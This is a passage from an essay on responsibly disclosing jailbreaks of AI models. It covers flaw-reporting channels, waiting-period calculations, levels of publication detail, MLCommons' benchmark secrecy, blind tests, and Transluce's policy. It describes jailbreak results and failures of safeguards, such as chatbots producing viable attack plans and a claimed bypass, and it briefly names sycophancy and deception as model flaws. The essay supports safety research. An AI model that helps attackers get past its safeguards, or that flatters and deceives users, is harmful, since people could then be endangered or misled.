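Until developers adopt such terms, a critic who already has a jailbreak gives up more by signing than one who hasn't started looking. Before submitting the jailbreak, the critic should ask in writing for permission to warn other developers and to publish a short summary by a fixed date. If the developer refuses, the critic can still report it through an open address, but won't be paid.

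### Proposals for one report that reaches everyone

The most developed proposal comes from *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper with 34 authors from universities, companies and non-profits. Longpre and Appel summarise its three main parts in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

Researchers would file a standard flaw report. It would identify the system and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy that the behaviour violates. For harmful outputs, it would also give how often they occur, since a model may produce one only occasionally. A developer could then rank reports by urgency without writing back for basic facts.

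Developers would offer safe harbour to anyone who followed their rules of engagement. At present, terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and a developer could read either term broadly enough to cover ordinary safety testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful answers can violate a usage policy, and that existing safe harbours may not apply where jailbreaks are out of scope. Researchers who disclose how they found a flaw could therefore lose their accounts or face worse consequences.

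A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to the affected developers, hosting services and agencies, and eventually to the public. It would set the waiting period for sensitive flaws and handle requests to extend it. The decision about how long to wait would then no longer rest with a company that benefits from delay or a lone researcher who may be too angry or frightened to judge it well.

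Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would grade each one by a common standard, notify all affected companies at once and publish figures on how long repairs take. Participating developers would fund the rewards. In the meantime, they ask each developer to publish its grading rubric, keep its reporting channel open all year and share data on jailbreaks with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum has already arranged an agreement among its members to share such data, but the public can't see how much they share.

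Longpre and Appel want developers to accept anonymous reports, which would protect researchers who fear retaliation, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to check the identity of everyone who submits. Identity checks make more sense for people who will receive restricted questions or another company's data than for someone who only wants to send a warning. A clearinghouse could accept anonymous warnings and check identities before sharing anything in return.

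FLARE-AI, a free tool released on 1 July 2026, produces one machine-readable report for several recipients. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) first examined 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Even experienced AI researchers often didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

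FLARE-AI requires six answers and offers up to 30 fields. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI doesn't accept such material and directs users to the authorities instead, because possessing or sending it may be illegal. For other flaws, users can download the report and choose who receives it.

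A researcher could first report a flaw to CERT/CC, whose staff can review the report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. This would help a researcher who has found a flaw in one model but cannot check every product built on it.

FLARE-AI doesn't yet solve the delivery problem. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the launch version as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. A critic can still use it to prepare a thorough report, but should confirm that each recipient got it. Longpre and colleagues leave to later research whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

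Another possible coordinator is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which the Linux Foundation published as a proposal in August 2026. Organisations would report AI security incidents to it confidentially, and it would notify the affected parties, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Nvidia, Cisco and three other companies led the drafting.

### Working out how long to wait

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a few attackers have found a jailbreak on their own and together use it to cause harm 0.2 times a day while it is unpublished. Once someone publishes the method, harmful uses rise to 5 a day. Publication leads to a fix in 7 days, and a private report leads to one in 60.

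Publishing at once costs 5 × 7 = 35 harmful uses.

Reporting privately costs 0.2 × 60 = 12.

Private reporting is better here, and it stays better unless the fix takes more than 35 ÷ 0.2 = 175 days. In general, waiting is better as long as

days until a private fix < (daily uses after publication × days until a public fix) ÷ daily uses while secret

The answer can change with fairly small changes in the inputs.

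| Change to the example | Publish at once | Report privately |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 12 |
| Secret use is 0.6 a day | 35 | 36 |
| Publication brings a fix in 2 days | 10 | 12 |
| The private fix takes 200 days | 35 | 40 |
| Published use is 50 a day | 350 | 12 |

The critic usually knows none of these inputs. Secret use is the hardest to estimate because attackers don't report it. The developer may be able to find some of it in its logs, so the critic should ask the developer to check. Nobody can observe use after publication until it is too late to change the decision to publish. Developers don't routinely publish their repair times, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to publish them.

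The calculation also treats every harmful use as equally bad, although one successful attack with a biological weapon would do more harm than a great many phishing emails. It assumes that a fix ends all misuse, but people who have read a published method may look for variations that still work. Both points favour waiting when the possible harm is catastrophic. But the calculation also leaves out the users who could have protected themselves if they had known about the flaw, which favours waiting less.

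Waiting can do more harm than publishing at once if the developer never acts. Suppose that the critic sets a 90-day deadline and publishes the method if nothing has happened by then. If the developer ignores the report, the total harm in this model is 0.2 × 90 + 35 = 53, compared with 35 for publishing at once. If the only possible outcomes are a fix on day 60 and no private fix at all, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of a fix is above 44%.

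Suppose the critic can tell by day 14 that the developer is ignoring the report. Publishing then would bring the total harm to 2.8 + 35 = 37.8, and waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a fix is above just 11%. Trying a private report first therefore adds little harm if the critic watches for early signs of neglect. If those signs appear, the critic can go to a coordinator instead of publishing the method, since a coordinator may get an answer where the critic couldn't.

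The number of affected developers also matters. Suppose the jailbreak works on four companies' models, with the same invented numbers for each. If the critic tells one company and publishes after it fixes the flaw on day 60, that company's model accounts for 12 harmful uses. Each of the other three accounts for 12 before publication and 35 after, which brings the total for all four to 153. If the critic tells all four companies on the first day and they fix the flaw within 60 days, the total is 48. If one of them needs 90 days and the critic waits for it, the total rises only to 54.

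Telling four companies makes a leak more likely, which is one of Google Project Zero's reasons for telling only the vendor responsible. In this example, a public leak on day 30 would raise the total for all four companies to 164. Telling only one company would be better only if telling all four made that leak about 90% likely. The case for telling all the affected companies together is strong when several models share a jailbreak.

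Google Project Zero's 90-day deadline is a reasonable upper limit to start from, but a shorter one can often be justified for a hosted model because users don't have to install a fix. Anthropic's 30-day and 45-day periods are a useful precedent because an AI developer chose them for other companies' flaws. The critic can set a date for publishing a summary without promising to publish the method that day.

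The wording of the deadline also matters, because Anthropic's general policy denies safe harbour to anyone who attaches conditions or threats to a report. "I plan to publish a summary without the method on 1 March" is safer than "fix this or I will post the prompt".

### When a private report goes wrong

Silence is the easiest problem to spot. Barton-Cooper says he sent his October 2025 report to the address that xAI's bounty programme gave for model issues and got only an automated reply. xAI's side of the story isn't public. An automated reply doesn't show that anyone has read the message. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to its general bounty within three business days, so it is reasonable to write again after a week without a human answer.

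A second message sometimes works. Mindgard, a British company that tests AI security, emailed the Chinese developer Moonshot AI about jailbreaks of two models on 27 July 2026 and wrote again about a week later. Aliyeva reports in *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations* that Moonshot then began an internal review, though there is no way to know whether the second email prompted it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that they have needed personal contacts, which most researchers don't have, to get findings to the right team. For researchers without such contacts, a coordinator is the best substitute.

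Companies may stay silent for legal reasons as well as through disorganisation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer may avoid documenting risks because the record could help someone sue it for negligence. If so, a reminder to the same inbox won't help much. Sending a copy to an independent coordinator is more useful because it creates a record that the developer doesn't control.

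Secrecy can become open-ended even without an NDA. In its general policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it confirms in writing that they may. The policy sets no date for that confirmation. It is an early sign of trouble when a developer asks for more time without saying what it has done or what remains. The critic should agree to an extension only for a named piece of work and with a new date.

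A developer may also grade the flaw as less serious than it is. In both biology programmes, the company has discretion over the reward for a partial success, and Anthropic grades submissions by an internal rubric. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, developers contest the severity of even FAR.AI's findings and decide on their own when to repair the flaws. A low grade may be correct, since researchers have their own reasons to exaggerate, but it is a warning sign if it comes without an explanation or is based only on the harmless example that the critic sent. The critic can propose an outside expert to settle the disagreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a formal appeal of this kind, in which a company's leaders would have to sign off on any decision to overrule the expert.

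A leak shortens the reasonable wait, because the critic can no longer assume that few people are secretly using the flaw. The first sign may be a second researcher reporting the same finding, a post that uses the same wording or an unexplained rise in matching requests in the developer's logs. The critic should tell every recipient the same day and ask for an emergency fix. Google Project Zero's seven-day limit for flaws already under attack is reasonable here too.

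The critic should not publicly confirm that the leaked text works, because that would advertise it to attackers who haven't seen it. A public warning can name only the affected model and the kind of harm.

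## Choosing how much to publish and how to be believed

Once the developer has fixed the flaw or the waiting period has run out, the critic has to decide how much to tell the public. The critic can choose among several levels of detail. Other people can confirm a finding without the public seeing the method, so a critic who withholds it doesn't have to rely on trust alone.

### Seven levels of detail

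Suppose a developer claims that its model reliably refuses to help with some harm H, and a critic has a jailbreak that gets the model to help. Each level in the table adds to the levels above it.

| Level | What the critic publishes | What the argument gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | That a weakness exists | A warning, which rests on the critic's word | Little, except a reason to keep looking if earlier searches had failed |
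| 2 | Which property fails, such as "the model gives detailed help with H" | Readers know which safety claim is in dispute | A model and a subject worth trying |
| 3 | How often it fails, and under what conditions | A result that can contradict a precise claim and that a tester can check | A rough idea of which models are cheapest to attack |
| 4 | The broad class of cause | Other developers and researchers can look for the same weakness | Far fewer places to search |
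| 5 | A cleaned example | A picture of what the failure looks like | A pattern to copy |
| 6 | A working method | Anyone can check the result | Anyone can use the jailbreak |
| 7 | Automated code | Quick tests on many systems | Attacks in bulk, by people with no skill |

Level 3 is usually the best place to stop. A developer can dismiss the bare announcement of a flaw as theoretical, as software vendors once did, but a failure rate contradicts a specific claim. Attackers learn little from a failure rate, just as they learn little from FAR.AI's ranking of models.

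Level 4 mostly helps people who build or study other models. A skilled attacker may be able to guess the rest from it, so the critic should normally share it privately with the affected developers and publish it only after their fixes have passed testing.

Publishing the cleaned example at level 5 is often a poor choice. Attackers can copy it, as with any template hazard, and it is weak evidence because anyone can fake a transcript and readers can't run it to check. It is safer to describe the answer in a sentence and have a named expert vouch for how serious it was.

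A working method convinces almost everyone. Publishing it is reasonable when it doesn't help attackers, or when an independent tester has tried variations of it and failed to get any past the fix. Code that automates the method rarely strengthens an argument about safety, because people who doubt the method can try it by hand. The code's legitimate use is testing many systems, and the critic can share it with testers for that purpose.

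Level 1 would be more useful if somebody kept a catalogue. Sidhpurwala and colleagues have proposed public identifiers for AI safety hazards and a standard format for recording which hazards people have reported in a model and which the developer has fixed. A buyer could see from such a record that a flaw had been fixed, without learning how it worked.

How far down the table a critic needs to go depends on the claim. AISI announced that it had developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours, but it didn't publish the method. The announcement was enough to refute a claim that no expert could break the model in a day. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* complains that outsiders still have no idea whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough. The complaint is fair, because six hours is a measure of effort, and readers also needed to know how many requests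 the jailbreak unlocked and whether the repair worked.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, went further down the table in a covert test whose results it published on 18 November 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that investigators randomly split the four most-used chatbots (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) between two attack scenarios, two to each. All four refused at first, but in under 12 hours each had produced an attack plan that the GAO called viable.

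The GAO withheld its prompts and labelled the chatbots A to D, so readers can't tell which company's model produced which plan. This anonymity does little to weaken the argument, because all four failed and no company can claim that its consumer product reliably refused. The labels prevent readers from ranking the chatbots, but a ranking based on one scenario per chatbot would have been weak anyway.

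The amount of detail the GAO published about the plans is harder to justify. It left out one location so that the report couldn't serve as a blueprint, but it named the kinds of jailbreak it had used and gave several features of the plans. To refute the safety claims, it only needed to report that qualified people had judged the plans viable. The extra detail makes the report more alarming without making it easier to check.

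### What MLCommons published and what it withheld

MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, released a test of jailbreak resistance in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) explains the disclosure decisions in unusual detail, which makes the benchmark a good example of how a careful group decided what to publish.

The team tested eight open-weight models. It started with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, including hate, violent crime and indiscriminate weapons. It sent each request to the models directly and then sent versions rewritten with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons calls the difference the Resilience Gap:

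Resilience Gap = safe responses to direct requests − safe responses under attack = 88.92% − 81.35% = 7.57 percentage points

The gaps behind that average varied widely between models. The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, had a mean gap of about 21 points. If every model counts equally, the eight gaps add up to about 61 points and the three smaller models account for about 63, so the five larger models had a mean gap of roughly zero, or slightly less. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than when asked directly.

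A negative gap doesn't prove that a model is robust. Maple and colleagues suggest that a model may have failed to understand the rewritten request, or may have refused because the message looked like a jailbreak, regardless of what it asked for. The grader may also have made mistakes. The attacks were single messages taken from existing work, so a persistent attacker who adapts to the model's answers might do much better.

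| Material | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each model | Overall grade and Resilience Gap | Results by type of harm and by type of attack |
| Results for all models together | Averages by type of harm and by type of attack | Nothing at this level |
| Attacks | A classification of attack types and the rules for choosing among them | The specific attacks, rewritten prompts, settings and code |
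| Requests | Their source, a public set of about 12,000, and how the team selected them | Which attack went with which request |
| Grading | The rubric, the rules for a violation and the measured error rates | The grader's component models, instructions and thresholds |

MLCommons withholds its attacks even though it took them from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. The team tried different settings for each attack on about 15 separate requests and kept the ones that worked best. Publishing the attacks with their settings would save an attacker that work and let developers prepare for the test.

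The rubric gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful conduct as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. The team then combines these scores into a single verdict, so an "unsafe" verdict doesn't by itself show how useful the answer would be to an attacker. Readers can recognize this limitation from the public rubric without seeing the prompts.

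Readers can also assess a mistake that the team reported, even though the team didn't name the jailbreak involved. The jailbreak used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write its prompts, and a version of that model was among the eight tested. This may have made the tested version look weaker than it is. The jailbreak supplied about one eleventh of the attacks on it, so leaving it out could lower the model's unsafe rate by at most a tenth of its safe rate. If the model had responded unsafely to 30% of attacks, for example, the corrected figure couldn't be below 23%. Maple and colleagues say that the correction wouldn't change the model's grade.

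Secrecy limited what the team could test. The team chose open-weight models partly to control who kept copies of its prompts, and partly because the terms of hosted models may forbid this kind of testing. The benchmark therefore includes no results for the closed models that most people use.

### Judging material by its worst realistic harm

Nobody can take back a published result, so MLCommons treated each decision to publish as permanent. It judged material by the worst harm that could realistically follow, rather than by the harm to be expected in a typical case. For each type of harm, the team considered:

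- how severe the harm would be and how many people it could affect
- whether anyone could reverse it
- whether the content has a lawful use
- whether attackers lack information or lack materials
- how capable the people likely to act on it are

At worst, an attack with indiscriminate weapons would be a catastrophe that is hard to contain, and it is partly a lack of specialist knowledge that stops attackers. MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed for this category than an average across all models.

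The team considered child sexual exploitation, the only category whose content has no lawful use, just as carefully but reached a different conclusion. Child-safety experts advised that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to such abuse, so MLCommons expects to publish them in future. The conclusion differs largely because these organisations could use the results to protect children. They can see from an average across models that there is a problem, but not which product's maker to press about it.

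The weakness of a worst-case rule is that an imaginative person can find a catastrophe that might follow from almost any disclosure. The rule relies on the word "realistic" to prevent this, but Maple and colleagues list their considerations without weights or a cut-off, so two careful groups could apply the same list and disagree. The rule is still better than a blanket ban because the group has to name the harm it fears, and outsiders can then argue about how realistic that harm is.

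MLCommons held back each model's results by type of harm for a different reason. A member organisation proposed that results this sensitive should come with margins of error, and the team agreed but couldn't yet calculate adequate ones.

One obstacle is the automated grader, whose error rate is still above the team's target. It labels each response only as safe or unsafe, so any margin of error the team calculated would account for sampling error but not for the grader's uncertainty. The grader also tends to label safe responses as unsafe. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 2%, and the grader catches every unsafe response but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The measured rate would be 2% + (0.05 × 98%), or 6.9%, more than three times the true rate.

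The small number of requests makes matters worse. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 19% of attacks in one category. The usual approximation for a 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the measured rate and *n* the number of independent trials. If the team had tried 11 attacks on each of the 24 requests, it would have 264 responses and a margin of about 5 percentage points. But rewritten versions of one request probably tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would be only 24 independent trials and the margin would be about 16 points. A model at 19% could then easily be safer than one at 10%. Adding more requests would narrow this margin but leave the grader's error as it is.

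The averages that MLCommons did publish for each type of harm come from the same requests and the same grader, so they share much of this problem. Subtracting the direct rate from the rate under attack cancels some of the grader's error, but only if the grader errs equally often on both. Still, results that name a product can reasonably be held to a higher standard of accuracy, because a wrong figure for one model can lead customers to choose a more dangerous one, while a wrong average misleads readers slightly.

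### The argument for releasing everything

JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark, took the opposite approach. According to Maple and colleagues, its creators published their set of harmful behaviours, the attack materials and the evaluation settings, and required anyone submitting results to release theirs too.

This lets a student with no contacts rerun the test, and anyone who doubts the grader can run it on the same responses and look for mistakes. Nobody has to ask for access from an author who may not welcome criticism.

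Maple and colleagues reply that developers can raise a model's score without making it more robust, by training it on public prompts or tuning its answers to score well with a public grader. If a benchmark has 100 public prompts and a developer blocks exactly those, the model scores perfectly, but slightly changed versions of the prompts may still work. Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk, a study that found that most public benchmarks have almost no useful life. Other teams have tried compromises: JBDistill generates fresh prompts, and SORRY-Bench restricts access to its data and issues new versions.

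MLCommons's own results could have part of this problem, because its 264 requests come from a public practice set. If developers have trained on those requests, their models will look safer when asked directly, and the Resilience Gap will look larger than it should. MLCommons plans to move to a private set.

The argument about training applies only to tests that someone wants to reuse. A critic who has refuted a single claim doesn't need the prompt to keep working. If the developer trains the model to resist it, the report has achieved at least part of its purpose. The only reason to withhold the prompt is therefore the risk of misuse, and when misuse is not a concern, the JailbreakBench approach is better.

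Releasing a method also helps reproducibility less than supporters of release hope. MLCommons sometimes failed to match the success rates in the original papers, even with the published descriptions. Some papers count an attack as successful if the model doesn't refuse, while others require an answer that fulfils the harmful request. Some of the attacks were also years old, and newer models may resist them better. Anyone who wants a result to be reproducible should therefore state exactly what counted as a success, which model version they tested, when, and with what settings, nearly all of which is safe to publish.

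### Ways to prove a withheld finding

A critic's claim is most convincing when a competent outsider gets the same result. The critic gives the outsider the method in private. The outsider then runs it on an account the critic doesn't control and reports publicly what happened.

The tester should also record which model produced each answer. Claude Fable 5, for instance, redirects some sensitive requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so an apparent failure by Fable 5 may have come from the weaker model.

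A hosted model can change overnight, so it is better to arrange for a tester before reporting the flaw and run the reproduction within the first few days. If the critic waits until the developer disputes the finding, the developer may already have blocked the jailbreak, and a failed reproduction won't show whether the original finding was correct.

#### A confidential appendix

The critic can publish a report and put the prompts, full answers and scoring records in a private appendix. FAR.AI, for example, offers its unredacted report to selected readers. Experts who read the appendix can catch mistakes that rerunning the test would miss, such as scoring an answer as dangerous when it wouldn't work.

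The weakness of an appendix is that its author usually chooses who may read it. MLCommons keeps complete records for authorised auditors and researchers, and the review so far has included a check of the attack code by one of its member organisations. A member may have the right expertise, but it also has a stake in the benchmark's reputation. Readers would have more reason to be confident if the author published the access conditions in advance and let someone else decide who meets them.

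#### A cryptographic fingerprint

A critic who wants to keep a report private for now can publish its fingerprint, a string of 64 characters that a function such as SHA-256 computes from the file. Changing even a comma in the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. If the critic publishes the string today and the file next year, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the file hasn't changed.

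If the date is reliable, this proves that the file existed in exactly that form by the day the fingerprint appeared. It doesn't prove who wrote the file or that its contents are true, because a fingerprint of an invented jailbreak looks just like a fingerprint of a real one. A dishonest critic could also publish fingerprints of ten contradictory reports and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right.

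The critic should add a long random string to the file before fingerprinting it. Otherwise, if the file is short or predictable, an attacker can recover its contents by computing the fingerprint of every likely version and looking for a match. The critic should also fingerprint the summary, the results and the method separately, so that they can reveal the summary later without the method.

Saar Amar, a Microsoft researcher, seems to have used a fingerprint this way for a flaw in Apple's software. According to Sophos' *Microsoft researcher found Apple 0-day in March, didn't report it*, he described the flaw in a "hashed document" and expected to hold it back from March until August. Sophos notes one argument for such a delay: a more complete exploit often lets the vendor repair the flaw more thoroughly. But somebody else apparently found the flaw in the meantime and used it in attacks. A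 fingerprint can show who knew about a flaw first, but it doesn't protect anybody, so a critic should also send the report to the developer.

#### A blind test

The sceptic can choose the requests. This deals with the suspicion that the critic tried a thousand requests and reported the few that worked.

Suppose the two sides agree on a type of harm, a version of the model, one attempt per request and a definition of success. The sceptic picks 20 requests that the critic has never seen. An independent tester sends each request twice, once as written and once with the jailbreak, then passes all 40 answers to a grader who doesn't know which ones used the jailbreak. The sceptic sees the scores but not the jailbreak.

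If the jailbreak works on 18 of the 20 requests, the observed rate is 90%, but with so few requests the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 68% to 99%. If the true rate were 68%, 18 or more successes would happen only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 99%, 18 or fewer would be about as rare.

Whether that is good enough depends on what the critic wants to show.

- If the developer claims that no jailbreak succeeds more than 1% of the time, 18 successes are far more than the critic needs. At a true rate of 1%, even two or more successes in 20 would happen only 1.7% of the time.
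- If the critic claims a universal jailbreak by FAR.AI's three-quarters standard, 18 out of 20 falls short, because the true rate could be 68%. A score of 19 would just be enough. So would 36 out of 40, which is also 90% but puts the lower limit at about 76%.

The direct requests matter as much as the others because if the model answers five of the 20 without a jailbreak, the jailbreak may account for only 13 of the 18 successes.

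The number of attempts also matters. If the critic gets five tries at each request and succeeds on 90% of requests, the chance of success on a single try may be only about 37%, since 1 − 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.9. Both figures are useful, but a reader who confuses them will misjudge the safeguard.

Both sides can still cheat. A critic who runs the test alone could write the answers by hand, so an independent tester has to run it. A sceptical developer could tighten its filters on the day of the test, so the tester should use an ordinary account at an unannounced time. The 20 requests can be milder ones that the same safeguard is meant to block, unless the dispute is about the most dangerous requests.

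With a blind test behind it, a public statement can be short. A hypothetical critic might write:

> On 1 March an independent tester ran our jailbreak on the version of the model released in February, with its public safeguards on. The model gave detailed help with 18 of 20 prohibited requests that another expert had chosen. It refused all 20 when the tester asked directly. We sent the method to the developer the next day and are not publishing it.

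This is a level 3 disclosure. The developer can dispute the tester's independence, the choice of requests or the definition of success, but it can't plausibly claim that the flaw is theoretical.

#### Secure hardware

Sometimes neither side wants to hand its material to anyone. The developer may refuse to let its model leave its control, while the tester may fear that the developer will train on the test prompts. Secure hardware can help by running the model and the test inside a protected part of a computer. The hardware produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of which software is running there.

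MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) covers a pilot of this approach with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The added computing cost was estimated at under 5%, based on measurements by the chipmaker Nvidia. The larger expense was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

The pilot still required trust in Google. Outsiders have validated how Google builds the operating system it used, but they can't reproduce an individual build, because each one uses private signing keys. Google's services also sign and check the attestation, so it would reassure anyone who distrusts Google less than the word "attestation" suggests. The pilot ran on a single graphics processor, and the next milestone is to run on clusters of machines. According to MINT Research, the public never saw a score for the model, so the pilot is evidence that such an arrangement can run, but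 not of how safe the model is.

### When secrecy protects a weak claim

A critic can say that the details are too dangerous to publish whether the finding is dangerous or worthless. Developers and governments can use the same excuse to avoid questions about safeguards.

In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, someone known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got around its safeguards, according to SecurityWeek. Pliny is well known for jailbreaks, so the claim was plausible. Anthropic had said that extensive internal and external testing showed the model was not easy to jailbreak. It disputed Pliny's claim and said it had found no evidence that anyone had got past its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous content, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

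Both could be right, because the model's own refusals and its classifiers are separate safeguards. Someone who gets past the refusals has bypassed a safeguard, even if the classifiers still work. Readers can't tell from "liberated" which safeguard failed, for which requests or how often. Pliny's reputation is a good reason for a tester to investigate the claim, but it can't establish those facts. A blind test on requests that the classifiers are supposed to block would have established them, and so would a count from Anthropic of how many such requests got through.

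A finding by Amazon researchers led the US government to restrict the same model. The dispute over that finding went worse because the restriction came before any public evidence. A week after Anthropic withdrew the model, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that nobody outside knew whether the finding was a severe jailbreak, or even a jailbreak at all. People couldn't tell whether officials were acting on national security grounds or out of dislike for Anthropic.

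By then an outsider, the disclosure specialist Katie Moussouris, had posted an account. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, drew attention to it on 16 June. Moussouris wrote that the supposed jailbreak was ordinary code repair followed by several manual steps. The researchers had tested the models on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Planting flaws is a sound way to test a model, because the tester knows the right answers and the model can't have seen those flaws in training.

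Her account made the dispute more specific, and she had no product to defend. But it was one expert's reading of a document the public couldn't see. If the government or Amazon had published how many planted flaws each model found, readers could have compared Fable 5 with weaker models. Those counts wouldn't have helped an attacker, so the risk of misuse was a poor reason to withhold them.

That suggests we can judge an appeal to secrecy by where the withheld item would sit in the table of seven levels. The appeal is probably fair if the item is a prompt or a piece of code, but there is seldom a safety reason to hide a count, a definition or a date. The missing counts behind OpenAI's "ten times" comparison, for instance, belong at level 3.

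Even when material is too dangerous to publish, its owner can usually let someone check it in confidence. If a company or government refuses that too, readers have reason to doubt its claim. A lone researcher's refusal also leaves the claim unconfirmed, but it is weaker evidence that the claim is false, because the researcher may not know a suitable tester or may fear a lawsuit.

The White House doesn't plan to publish the details of its framework for assessing the cyber risks of frontier models, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. It has discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, and wants companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Critics object that nobody approves medicines or cars by a secret method. Reed, who wrote the piece, replies that the government doesn't yet have a finished method to hide.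 He adds that early knowledge of what models can do in cyber offence and defence is strategically valuable and worth keeping private.

The strategic argument is a good reason to hide what the tests find, but a much weaker reason to hide how officials decide whether a model passes. MLCommons, for example, published its rubric while withholding its attacks. Reed's other point is a reason against secrecy. If there is no settled method yet, secrecy hides that from the public, who may then trust an approved model more than the assessment deserves.

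### What the law lets developers remove

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety documents. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But they must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as they can without defeating its purpose, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

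Under the phrase "as far as the reason allows", a developer could argue that even the explanation is too sensitive to publish. The duty to keep the original document partly addresses this problem, because an investigator who later obtains it can compare it with the published version and see whether the justification was honest.

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove material that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to justify each removal publicly, but they must give the fuller documents to the EU's AI Office, so readers depend on that regulator to catch bad redactions.

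Both sets of rules bind developers and require nothing of outside critics. But a critic could follow the Californian rule voluntarily by stating what kind of material is missing and why, and by keeping the original where an independent tester can see it. Trade secrets are the only Californian ground for withholding material that a critic should not use. A researcher who sells testing services may well want to keep a method from competitors, but that is a commercial reason, and the researcher should tell readers so.

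## Publishing when no fix is coming

An embargo gives a developer time to repair a flaw before more attackers hear of it. If nobody will repair the flaw, the embargo has no purpose and no natural end, and it still keeps users from taking precautions.

In the earlier waiting-time example, publishing a jailbreak increased its use but also brought a quick fix. Without a fix, the increased use would continue for as long as people ran the system. A critic who knows no fix is coming has less reason to delay a warning but more reason to withhold the method, perhaps permanently.

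### Why a flaw may stay unfixed

Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can fix its flaws only in the next version. A short period of private notice may still help, because companies that host the model for customers can add their own filters. How reliably the model refuses requests matters less when people can run it in private, so it makes sense for the critic to test claims about what the model can do instead, and publish the score.

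Other flaws can only be partly fixed. The developer blocks most attacks of a certain kind, but nobody knows how to stop the rest. An embargo is useful until the partial fix is in place, but extending it until there is a complete fix could delay publication forever.

Behavioural flaws such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can do harm without an attacker. A developer may reduce sycophancy in later models, but no patch removes it. Users who know about it can protect themselves, for instance by checking with a doctor when a chatbot agrees that a symptom is harmless. A warning about a jailbreak protects fewer people, because the victims often aren't users.

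### Transluce's policy

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, treats fixable security flaws and behavioural flaws differently. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible weakness that meets three conditions:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious actors could reasonably be expected to exploit it, gain meaningful uplift and cause concrete harm in the near term.
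- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce generally tells the developer first about most conventional security flaws and a small minority of weaknesses in AI safeguards, including universal jailbreaks and severe weaknesses related to hacking or biology. It may also tell other developers and hosting companies if the flaw could affect them. If the system is already public, Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days before publishing. It extends that deadline only by mutual agreement, and only if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw.

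Transluce's second class, behavioural flaws, covers most other problems with models' behaviour and safeguards, including sycophancy, deception, manipulation, hate speech and a model's ability to notice that someone is testing it. Transluce has no standard waiting period for these flaws. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing, considering whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the wait, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. It may publish at once if the news would help people choose safer products without helping attackers much.

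A developer that calls a flaw impossible to fix gives up the best argument for an embargo. Google has told researchers that fully preventing jailbreaks may not be feasible. If that also meant it couldn't fix a particular jailbreak, a critic could reasonably ask what notifying Google privately would achieve.

A universal jailbreak of an open-weight model may be as dangerous as one of a hosted model, but it doesn't meet the condition because there is no feasible way to fix copies that people have already downloaded. Read literally, the policy therefore groups it with sycophancy, even though Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability. However, an exception for information hazards lets Transluce withhold details that would foreseeably cause more harm than benefit, especially where nobody could feasibly patch the flaw.

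There are four other exceptions:

- Transluce may keep back some attack strings so that it can later check whether a fix works.
- It may give no advance notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers.
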